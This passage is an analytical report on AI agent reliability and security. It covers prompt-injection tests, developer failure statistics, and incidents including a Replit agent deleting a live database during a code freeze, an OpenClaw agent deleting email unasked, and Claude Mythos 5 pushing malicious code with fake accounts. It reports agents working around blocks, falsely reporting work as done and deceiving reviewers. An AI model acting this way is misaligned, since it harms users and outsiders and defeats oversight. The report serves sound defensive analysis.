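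Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In the second test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one. No model made this mistake when it could compare the two sites.

The 15% in the payment test is a share of the models tested. The share of visiting agents that paid would also depend on how many people use each model and how many of their agents can spend money. Zscaler confirmed two attempts and showed in a sandbox that one of them could have worked. Its report mentions no victims, but a victim might never notice or report a $3 payment.

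Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which shows intent but not success. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy OpenClaw installation and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the control software directly, which suggests that an attacker does not need to mislead the agent if the installation is badly configured.

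### OpenAI's research tasks

The most detailed figures on reliability at work come from AI companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

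The other 54% of tasks include both failures and tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

According to the September report, OpenAI was using an AI agent to read the records of each session, estimate how long the task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain, for example, a measured success rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks had succeeded.

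Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they learn from experience what it can do. The doubling since March could therefore partly reflect better choices of task, or it could understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work within the same time range. OpenAI observed in September that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which favours the second explanation.

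A success rate of 46% on these tasks implies a 50% time horizon of no more than a few hours, far below METR's latest figures. OpenAI's conditions are also unusually good in some respects. By October its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. An office worker who asks an agent to file expenses has neither that budget nor a researcher's skill in directing agents, though the task may well be easier.

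### Anthropic's review of 886 uses

For its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic examined transcripts of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model by its own staff. Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped the results. The card gives the size of five groups, with an example of each.

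| Problem | Uses affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | reported a software release as healthy after checking one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type built up |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 (1.8%) | claimed to have tested a revenue report from end to end; it failed as soon as the user ran it |
| Worked around a block | 9 (1.0%) | tried to pass off its code as the user's to avoid a second review |
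| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 (0.5%) | used a screenshot tool that could have taken over the user's browser during a video meeting |
| Invented important details | 3 (0.3%) | reported a security problem on the basis of a test it had never run |

If the groups don't overlap, these problems affected 8.2% of the sample, and most were false or careless reports. The first example casts some doubt on OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring training runs. An agent that always reports "no problem" is right whenever nothing has gone wrong, so the success rate depends on how often the runs had problems.

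Anthropic labels the third and fourth examples as reckless. A permission check stopped the agent in the third, and the fourth seems to have caused no harm. With only nine cases, sampling error means the true rate of working around a block could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.9%. Overall, Anthropic judges that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

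Smaller mistakes were probably much more common than 8.2%. The card also describes four sessions meant to represent a typical experience, and three of them contain a clear error. In one, which Anthropic calls largely successful, the agent overwrote work that another Claude session had just saved to the same place. It also told the user that a test had verified the result, although the code had changed since the test.

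A separate monitoring system, which covers most of Anthropic's internal traffic, found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, whereas the 1.0% in the sample is a share of sessions, which can each contain hundreds of responses. If every session had 100 responses, and one response worked around a block in 1% of sessions, the rate per completion would be 0.01%. The rate per session is more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task.

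The monitoring system found some cases that were more serious than those in the sample. In one, the agent bypassed a network restriction after writing in its reasoning that doing so could count as evading the security controls. In others, agents sharing a machine shut down each other's programs. Staff and outside testers also reported rare cases in which the model mistakenly treated a risky action as approved by the user. Approval prompts cannot prevent this mistake if the agent controls when they appear.

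### What developers publish

Most people outside these companies can't repeat such measurements, so they depend on what developers disclose. The AI Agent Index, a public database hosted by MIT, records these disclosures for each product. Its entry on ChatGPT agent shows that OpenAI, though comparatively open, leaves some information undisclosed.

As containment measures, the entry lists a remote virtual computer and limited network access from the terminal. The agent also signed every request it sent to a website, so a site that checked the signatures could tell the agent from a person.

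The information on testing is less balanced. OpenAI disclosed tests for prompt injection, bias, false statements, and biological and cyber risks, among others, but it used internal data for the prompt-injection tests and didn't disclose the data for the cyber tests. The only outside tester listed in the entry, SecureBio, examined biological risks, so a user who wants to know whether the agent will send an email to the wrong person has to rely on OpenAI's own results.

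An entry in the index measures disclosure, not safety. A developer may test its agent well but publish nothing, or may publish a long report and still sell a product that makes many mistakes. Disclosure does let people with no stake in the product compare it with others and criticize it.

### Who counts, and what they miss

The companies that scan for OpenClaw installations and hostile websites also sell protection, so they benefit from large numbers. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and competitors sometimes correct one another. Cruz, for instance, showed that a widely shared map of OpenClaw installations was inaccurate. The incentive affects the wording more than the numbers, as when "exposed" becomes "vulnerable" and then "compromised" as a story spreads.

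AI companies have mixed incentives when they report on their own agents. OpenAI published its figures to show how far its agents had come towards automating research. Anthropic collected its examples to support the conclusion that its model could not yet replace its researchers, so it had a reason to look for failures. Both companies studied skilled employees who know the models well, work mostly on code, and can often recognize a wrong answer.

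Users' expertise affects which mistakes get counted. In two of Anthropic's five examples, the user exposed the mistake by doubting a confident statement and asking again. During the review of the faulty release, the agent acknowledged that the user's objections had exposed a real error for the third time. Someone who knew less about the subject might have accepted the first answer, and the transcript would then have looked like a success to a reviewer with no other evidence. Even among experts, if the review found only half of the problems, the true share would be about 16% instead of 8.2%.

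The sample of 886 uses is also too small to reliably detect rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 9% chance of appearing in it. When Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from its models' behaviour from "very low" to "low", it cited recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It did not cite any change in its records of everyday work.

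## Incident reports and disclosed flaws

Unlike usage records, a detailed incident report can show what access an agent had, what it did with that access, and what stopped it. Most such reports come from the people affected, who can describe only what they noticed. Security researchers also publish flaws they have demonstrated, which show what an attacker could do but aren't evidence that any attacker has done it.

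### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the agent's task as building a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. The agent could have tested its work on sample records, but it had direct access to the live ones because Replit then used a single database for both, which Lemkin hadn't realized.

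After nine days, Lemkin declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes. According to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After some of its queries returned no data, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.

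Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback function that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying but also says the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so it may have stated a guess as fact. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible reason for a mistake without reliable information about why it happened.

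The Stack is sceptical of the whole story. Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of prompts, so outsiders can't judge how clear the freeze instruction was. "Production database" is also an overstatement for part of a quickly built experiment. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and confining the agent to the test version by default. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze. An agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the code, but separating the databases should protect the live data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent that reported such a loss instead of taking its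 word for it.

### The inbox and the forgotten instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to clean up an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent ran on Yue's Mac mini and had permission to delete messages. It had handled a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble.

In the real inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without asking, Dataconomy reports. Yue attributes this to the agent losing the instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*. When a task fills a model's context, the harness can replace older material with a shorter summary, and whatever the summary omits no longer influences the model. The practice inbox was probably too small to trigger this, so weeks of success there revealed little about the risk.

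Yue noticed the deletions on a phone, but commands telling the agent to stop had no effect. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," Yue wrote in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Yue stopped the agent by ending its processes on the machine. The damage would have been greater if Yue had been out of the house or hadn't been watching. Some of the deleted messages may have been recoverable, since many mail services keep them for a few weeks.

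The agent apologized and promised not to do it again. The promise alone doesn't prevent a repeat, because the next compaction could remove it like any other text. A harness rule that blocks each deletion until the user approves would survive compaction. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence.

### The browser that opened unasked

An agent can also do more than its user expects without causing any damage. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Code a screenshot and a one-line request to find out why a text box had an unwanted scrollbar. The agent ran outside a sandbox and could use the terminal with all of Willison's access.

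Willison left the computer for a few minutes and returned to see Firefox, an everyday browser on the machine, open by itself and go to the faulty page. Safari opened later, though nobody had told the agent to use a browser. The agent had built test pages, edited the application to make the text box appear without a click, and searched the list of open windows for the one to screenshot. It also changed a display setting for Chrome and later restored it.

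At one point macOS refused a command because the program lacked the Accessibility permission. The refusal blocked only one way to get the information, and the agent took its screenshot another way.

Nobody was harmed, and the agent's work led to a two-line fix. The session would have cost about $12 at full price. There was no product flaw to repair, because Claude Code was using access that Willison had given it. Willison worried about what the same persistence could do if hostile text in the code or a bug report took control of the agent, and concluded, "I really need to lock this thing down."

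### The code review that exposed passwords

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a programming assistant exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read the computer's stored variables instead. Programmers often keep passwords and keys in these variables so that their programs can use them.

The leak included passwords for live systems and tokens for human-resources software. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, although reviewing code seldom requires the passwords in them. Udinmwen attributes part of the problem to agents' lack of institutional memory, because a warning in one session doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

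A leaked password doesn't prove that anyone used it to break in, but its owner still has to replace it. The assistant acknowledged the leak, which is more helpful than a false assurance, but only after the passwords were out. TechRadar, which published the story, tags it with a product from the security company NordLayer. If NordLayer made the finding, it had a commercial reason to publicize it.

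### Flaws in Manus and Claude for Chrome

The accidents so far happened without an attacker. In October 2026, researchers at Salt Labs disclosed a way around the safeguards of Manus, an agent for general tasks. The attack could begin with a single email, according to *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Such an attack requires little of the victim, because an agent that sorts a mailbox has to read what strangers send. Salt Labs demonstrated what could happen but did not report that any customer had suffered a loss.

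Claude for Chrome is an extension, or add-on, from Anthropic that lets Claude work in the user's browser. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes this as one of four research findings about agents within about ten days. Another involved tampering with an agent's memory.

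Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. The user must first install the hostile extension, which makes the attack harder than sending an email. But people install extensions for small conveniences such as ad blocking, and this flaw gave any extension a route to private correspondence.

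Manifold's attack exploited the ordinary software that passes commands to Claude, rather than persuading the model with hostile text. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could still have carried out the request. This is a confused deputy problem in Hardy's original sense. Attack success rates from laboratory tests of models don't cover flaws of this kind.

### Mythos 5 and a real software project

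In the most serious case, investigators have found no harm, but the targets had never agreed to deal with an agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could attack computer networks. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents worked in virtual machines with open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

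In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and looked for other ways in. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that the agent tried to reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real network-scanning program whose developer had no connection with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used invented identities to press the developer to accept it.

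Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the code while looking for projects to contribute to. Demir told Reuters (2026) that after he posted a public warning, the agent insisted the code was harmless, and a second account, supposedly that of an engineer in Germany, agreed. The replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, he said, so he asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and it supported his suspicion. The developer rejected the code, and GitHub later suspended the fake accounts.

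XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when reviewers challenged the agent's code, the agent called it an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and then tried to add it again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI was not monitoring the tests in real time, so it had been relying on outsiders such as Demir without knowing it. It concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

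In some runs, faulty instructions made the problem worse by ruling out the route the agent needed for the intended solution, so it believed it could succeed only by exceeding its task. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people because it had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need these instructions.

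Another question is whether Mythos 5 thought the people were real. AISI researchers replayed the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to excuse its actions or to predict what it would do elsewhere.

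AISI says that the test conditions differ from those under which models are publicly available. This is true of most products, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that organizations invited to use Mythos 5 also get it without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. AISI has since begun requiring a justification for internet access in each test. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

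### A volunteer attacked in a blog post

An agent had already attacked an outsider in real use in February. It submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the project, rejected the code because the project didn't accept contributions from AI agents. Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, says the agent then used a blog to attack his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

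The agent accused him of "ego and insecurity", according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). It apologized the next day and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. An apology can limit the damage, but it doesn't remove copies of the post or reach everyone who read it. The policy didn't keep the agent out because it was a written rule, which an agent could overlook.

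Shambaugh didn't know at first who owned the agent, though its operator later came forward. It is hard to tell from the published text alone how much the agent decided for itself, because a person could have told it to write the post. The harm to Shambaugh was the same either way. Unlike Lemkin and Yue, he had not chosen to use an agent or given one any access, so he couldn't have protected himself by changing its permissions.

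### Patterns across the cases

In all six cases of agents causing trouble without an attacker, the agent had more access than it needed. The other features vary more.

| Case | Access beyond the task | Could anyone undo it? | Instruction that failed | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | the live records | yes, by restoring the data | the code freeze | that recovery was impossible |
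| OpenClaw inbox | deleting without approval | perhaps, if the mail service kept copies | "confirm before acting" | that it had broken the rule |
| Willison's browser | the user's browsers and list of windows | yes | none | how it had fixed the fault |
| Exposed passwords | stored passwords and tokens | only by replacing them | earlier warnings | that it had leaked secrets |
| Mythos 5 | the whole internet, to download tools | not the messages to real people | the limits of the exercise | that malicious code was harmless |
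| Matplotlib | a public blog | not fully | the project's policy | that the refusal was due to "ego and insecurity" |

The instructions failed for different reasons. Yue's instructions disappeared from the context, Lemkin's were repeated but had no effect, and AISI's were partly wrong. Better memory might have helped Yue but not Lemkin. Withholding access would have prevented the damage in both cases, so separating Replit's databases is a stronger remedy than another warning.

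Agents misled people in some cases and admitted fault in others. A false report does the most harm when it affects what the person does next. Lemkin might have abandoned data that he could restore, and Demir began to doubt a correct warning. In both cases, evidence from outside the agent established the facts. An honest admission is less useful than it seems, because Yue's emails were already gone and the passwords already exposed by the time the agents admitted fault.

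This pattern also partly reflects which sessions get reported, because people have little reason to write about an agent that had excessive access but did nothing unexpected. Willison's report is unusual because it describes a session that ended well.

### Searching for other cases

Even the AISI test, which has a known number of runs, doesn't give a usable rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but some of those runs had faulty instructions. The runs also influenced one another, so one bad run could lead to several more. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the exercise, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

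In the largest search for similar behaviour, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It disclosed them in July. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

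The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found no other cases as severe. The transcripts came largely from tests and training, and most showed no sign of a connection through which the model could have harmed anyone, so four cases in 481 million is not a measure of the risk of using an agent. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though the company held the complete record, and someone with an agent at home may have no record to search.

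Old incidents also may not show how newer models would behave. Replit's agent used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. To test whether a current model would make the same mistake, researchers would have to recreate the database, the code freeze and the nine days of conversation, and posts on social media don't contain enough detail for that.

AISI and Anthropic had the records to recreate the Mythos 5 incident, and both found that newer models attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognized they were being tested.

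## Cloud-hosted or local: which failures each contains

Moving the agent to another machine would have changed only some of these incidents. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, but it deleted messages from an email inbox, which it could have done just as easily from a data centre. By contrast, a hosted agent couldn't have opened Firefox on Willison's computer.

These cases suggest that a hosted machine protects the user's local files and home network, but not the accounts the agent is signed in to. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* similarly warns that isolation in the company's cloud service "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

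*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) supports the rule with a classification of nine kinds of harm from hostile web pages, sorted by the type of agent they can affect. Switching on the camera and stealing local files require an agent on the user's machine. Reading private messages, taking over an account and posting in the user's name require a signed-in session, which can be on a remote machine. The other four, such as giving the user false information, can affect any agent. The agents tested are out of date, but the classification still applies because it depends on the agent's access, not its model.

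The table shows what four failures could affect in each of the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | A hostile email takes over the agent | The agent deletes the wrong folder | The agent harms an outsider | An attacker takes over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's virtual computer | the mailbox and other accounts signed in there | files on that machine, and connected cloud storage | anyone the provider's network rules let it contact | possibly many customers' sessions |
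| Employer's cloud desktop | the work mailbox and other work accounts | the desktop's files and shared company folders | the internet, within the employer's rules | possibly many employees' sessions |
| User's own desktop | the mailbox, other open accounts and personal files | any personal file, including synchronized ones | the internet and the home network | one user's files and accounts |
| Virtual machine on the user's computer | the mailbox and whatever the user has shared | shared folders and the virtual machine's own files | the internet, and the home network unless a rule blocks it | one user's files and accounts |
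| Wholly local agent | the same as on the user's own desktop | the same as on the user's own desktop | the same as on the user's own desktop | one user's files and accounts |

### A hostile email

Suppose an attacker sent the email inviting the user to York, and the agent follows the instructions in it. The agent can read and forward the user's mail in all five arrangements, because the mail service checks the agent's credentials, not the kind of machine it runs on.

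In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw on a rented server with a working Gmail test account. They tried 50 hostile emails on each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 20% of cases with GPT-5.3-Codex, 6% to 12% with three other models, and 2% with Claude Opus 4.6. One goal was to make the assistant send a summary of private mail to a stranger. Newer models would probably resist more of these attacks, but running the assistant on a server separate from anyone's personal computer did not protect the mailbox.

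Attacks through group chat messages succeeded in all 15 cases with every model, probably largely because OpenClaw passed other members' messages to the model in the same form as the user's own. Moving OpenClaw to another machine wouldn't change how it passes on these messages.

Where the agent runs matters more for what it can reach beyond the mailbox. *MATRA* (2026), an analysis of OpenClaw's risks, models a developer who runs the agent on a personal workstation to answer customers' emails. The same machine holds the password to the business's live database and the keys to several outside services. A hostile email from a supposed customer could put all of these at risk. If the developer used a hosted agent with access only to the mailbox, the agent could not reach the database password.

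The rule needs a qualification because a hosted browser such as OpenAI's starts without the user's sign-ins, so it protects the accounts that the user never opens there. This protection shrinks as the user signs in to more sites.

A hosted service, like a credential broker, can also keep an attacker from stealing the credentials themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, connector tokens never enter the sandbox where a cloud session runs, because other servers make the calls to the mail service. This advantage comes from the design rather than from cloud hosting, since local software can also keep credentials out of a sandbox.

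*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents a virtual machine for the user's own hardware in which the agent has full control and holds working tokens. If an attacker steals a token, deleting the virtual machine doesn't revoke it. The user has to revoke it through the issuing service, from a device the agent doesn't control.

### The wrong folder

Suppose there is no attacker, and the agent deletes the wrong folder while filing the receipts from York. Recovery depends on the recycle bin or a backup if the folder was on the user's own disk, and may depend on the storage service if it was synchronized.

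If an agent deletes a folder on a hosted machine with snapshots, the user or an administrator can restore an earlier state, and any copies on the user's own computer are safe. But if the agent deletes the folder from the user's cloud storage through a connector, the snapshots don't help, and the loss is the same as with a local agent.

Disposable machines can also lose work by design. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that the service saves the files Claude delivers but doesn't keep Claude's other working files after the session. If Claude delivers only the total of an expense claim, the spreadsheet used to calculate it may be lost.

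Some protections work both in the cloud and locally. Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file, even if the user has turned off all other approvals. Anthropic also built a folder setting that lets Claude read and change files but not delete them, though Claude could still replace a file's contents with something useless. When Claude clicks on the user's screen, it bypasses the permission checks on its other tools, so the deletion prompt may not protect a folder that Claude drags to the bin.

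### Outsiders and the home network

A sandbox protects the machine it runs on but does little to protect people the agent can contact over the internet. Agents in isolated test environments with internet access have already tried to harm outsiders.

Network limits work best outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't change them. Anthropic sends all traffic from a cloud session's sandbox through a separate program that allows only approved destinations. Nagashima's virtual machine blocks addresses on the home network by default, but the rule is set inside the machine, so an agent with full control of it can remove the rule. The user can instead set a lasting rule on the host computer, but this takes more skill.

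Even a rule enforced outside the sandbox can have gaps. Cowork's network limits don't cover web search, page fetching, connectors or the Chrome extension, so an agent that can't contact a stranger's server may still be able to send that person an email.

Cloud hosting protects the home network more clearly. A local agent can try to contact the printers, cameras and storage drives in the user's home, some of which accept requests from any machine on the same network. The sandbox of a Cowork cloud session can't reach private network addresses. An employer's cloud desktop is less isolated if the employer connects it to internal systems so the agent can do its work.

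A hosted agent may also be easier for an outsider to stop, because a company operates the machine and can shut it down. If the agent runs at home, the outsider may see only a household's IP address. Scott Shambaugh, for example, didn't know at first who owned the agent that attacked him in a blog post.

### A compromised host

An attacker who takes over the user's own computer gets its files and signed-in sessions, whether or not an agent is installed. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent that stores its memory locally. The paper argues that local storage keeps the user's data out of breaches of central services, but concedes that a compromised local machine exposes the same data.

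The agent can also give the attacker a way in, as with OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 exposed installations in late March, about eight times Censys' count for the end of that month, so the true number is uncertain.

A security failure can expose more people's data on a hosted service than on a personal machine. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in agent platforms, reports that one physical machine serves agents from many customers. Platforms therefore run each agent in its own micro-VM. If a micro-VM's isolation failed, one customer's agent might reach another's data.

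Storing credentials centrally involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic's product for the workplace messaging service Slack keeps credentials in a central store outside the sandboxes. An attacker who takes over one sandbox finds no stored credentials there, but an attacker who takes over the store might get those of many customers.

People can disagree about which risk is worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over any given home computer, and a 0.1% chance per year of breaching a hosted service and exposing all of its million users. Each user is then 20 times less likely to be compromised on the service. Among a million home users, about 20,000 would lose their accounts every year. A breach of the service would expose all million users at once, but only about once in a thousand years. An individual might reasonably choose the service, while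 a government might worry more about the single large breach. The real chances are unknown, and attackers will put far more effort into a store of a million sessions than into one laptop.

An agent running on a personal machine still partly depends on a provider if its model is in the cloud, because the local harness carries out the actions that the provider's servers send back. Removing that dependence requires running the model locally too.

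### Noticing a problem and cutting off access

Once an agent has gone wrong, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and whether they can stop it.

| Arrangement | What can limit the damage | Who can notice | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's virtual computer | the provider's network rules, a fresh machine for each task | the provider, or the user from the session record | the user, by stopping the task and disconnecting accounts; the provider |
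| Employer's cloud desktop | the employer's rules for accounts and networks | the IT department | the IT department, for the desktop and work accounts |
| User's own desktop | app permissions, approval prompts, backups | mainly the user | the user, by stopping the program and ending its sessions |
| Virtual machine on the user's computer | the boundary and the list of shared folders | mainly the user | the user, by shutting it down and cancelling its tokens |
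| Wholly local agent | whatever limits the owner has set up | mainly the owner | the owner |

Wherever the agent runs, the mail service or bank can also detect unusual activity and block the account, although it may not know that an agent was responsible.

Isolation can make problems harder to notice. Companies often install software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's local virtual machine or a cloud session. Anthropic instead offers employers records of the agent's activity. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by Harmonic Security, which sells help with securing Cowork, says large customers can now retrieve transcripts of both cloud and local sessions. Local session history still stays on the employee's machine, where administrators can't delete it centrally.

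Local records also have weaknesses. Pluto Security reverse-engineered the desktop version of Cowork and found detailed logs that any program on the computer could read. When a user sent the agent a task from a phone, the logs didn't show which device it came from. Nagashima warns that an agent with full control of a virtual machine can alter the logs inside it, which is another reason to store them outside it.

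### Claude Cowork's three designs

The arrangements can overlap in one product, as they do in Cowork. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could see only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's working loop out of the virtual machine, so that only code runs inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

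In one case, data could get out even though the virtual machine's boundary held. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the shared folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic has since blocked requests from the virtual machine that use another account's credentials.

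Browser and screen control bypass the virtual machine. Pluto Security found that Claude browsed in the user's everyday copy of Chrome, with the user's own cookies and sessions, and that grouping Claude's tabs separated them only visually. Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications when it clicks and types on the screen. Claude asks before using each application and blocks some by default, including trading platforms.

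Most of the work now runs in the cloud. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans for individuals have run on its servers, while tasks that users had already started on their own computers still run locally. Some business customers can still choose to run tasks locally. Each cloud session gets a temporary machine that Anthropic removes when the session ends.

A cloud session can still reach the user's computer through the Claude desktop app, which lets it work with the screen, the Chrome browser and any folders the user has connected. If the user closes the app, the session loses this access but continues in the cloud, where it may still have the user's mailbox through a connector. Closing the app or shutting the laptop therefore protects only the computer, and a user who notices something wrong has to stop the session itself.

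Because of the app, a breach of the service could also affect people's own machines. An attacker who controlled the service might be able to send requests to every computer where the app was open. The user's folder limits would help only if the app enforced them without relying on the service.

### A separate machine at home

Another option is to give the agent its own computer at home, such as a spare laptop or a dedicated machine like Otto One. The agent then can't open files on the user's main computer unless the user shares or copies them. Nagashima considers this a credible choice for people with spare hardware, since there is no virtual machine for the agent to break out of. But if an attacker takes over the system, the owner has to restore it from outside. Physical separation also doesn't limit what the agent does over the network or protect the credentials it holds.

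Unlike a hosted machine, a home machine is on the home network by default, though many routers offer a guest network that keeps it away from other devices. Owners who open the agent's control page to the internet so they can reach it while they are out lose much of the benefit of keeping it at home.

Separate accounts would often help more than a separate computer. The user could give the agent its own email address and forward only the invitation to York. A hostile invitation could still mislead the agent, but the agent would have no old correspondence to send out and couldn't reset the user's passwords. Nagashima applies the same principle to programming by giving the agent narrow, short-lived tokens where services offer them and keeping the main passwords, recovery codes and billing settings on a device the agent can't control. This works equally well with a hosted agent.

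### The case for hosting

Cloud hosting mainly benefits people who would never set up a safe machine themselves. In a comparison of ways to isolate its programming agent, Anthropic rates the setup effort as high for a virtual machine and none for a cloud session. Local protections often depend on the owner to enable them. For example, OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

Keeping personal files away from the agent helps even when the model can't tell that anything is wrong. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with instructions to give to Claude Code. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude followed the instructions and sent keys stored on the employee's computer to an outside address. Claude had little reason to distrust the instructions because they came from the user. If it had been running on a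 hosted machine without those keys, it could not have sent them.

A provider can also fix a flaw on all its machines at once, whereas home users may run an old version for months. Anything an attacker installs on a disposable machine disappears when the machine is deleted. Central management lets one department of a company change the rules for every agent. For this reason, Microsoft recommends its cloud desktops to companies that run many agents.

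Starting a cloud session on a fresh machine doesn't always remove what an earlier attack left behind. Cloud sessions in Cowork share a memory with the user's ordinary chats, while local sessions don't use it. Anthropic warns that hostile text saved in an agent's memory can return every time the agent starts. A user who suspects an attack may therefore need to check the memory as well as end the session.

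### The case for running locally

The first security advantage of running locally is that a breach affects fewer people. An attacker who takes over one person's computer doesn't get other people's sessions and has to start again with the next person. The owner can also block the agent's network traffic at the router or unplug the machine without relying on a company's support desk. This works best when the owner is nearby, as Yue was.

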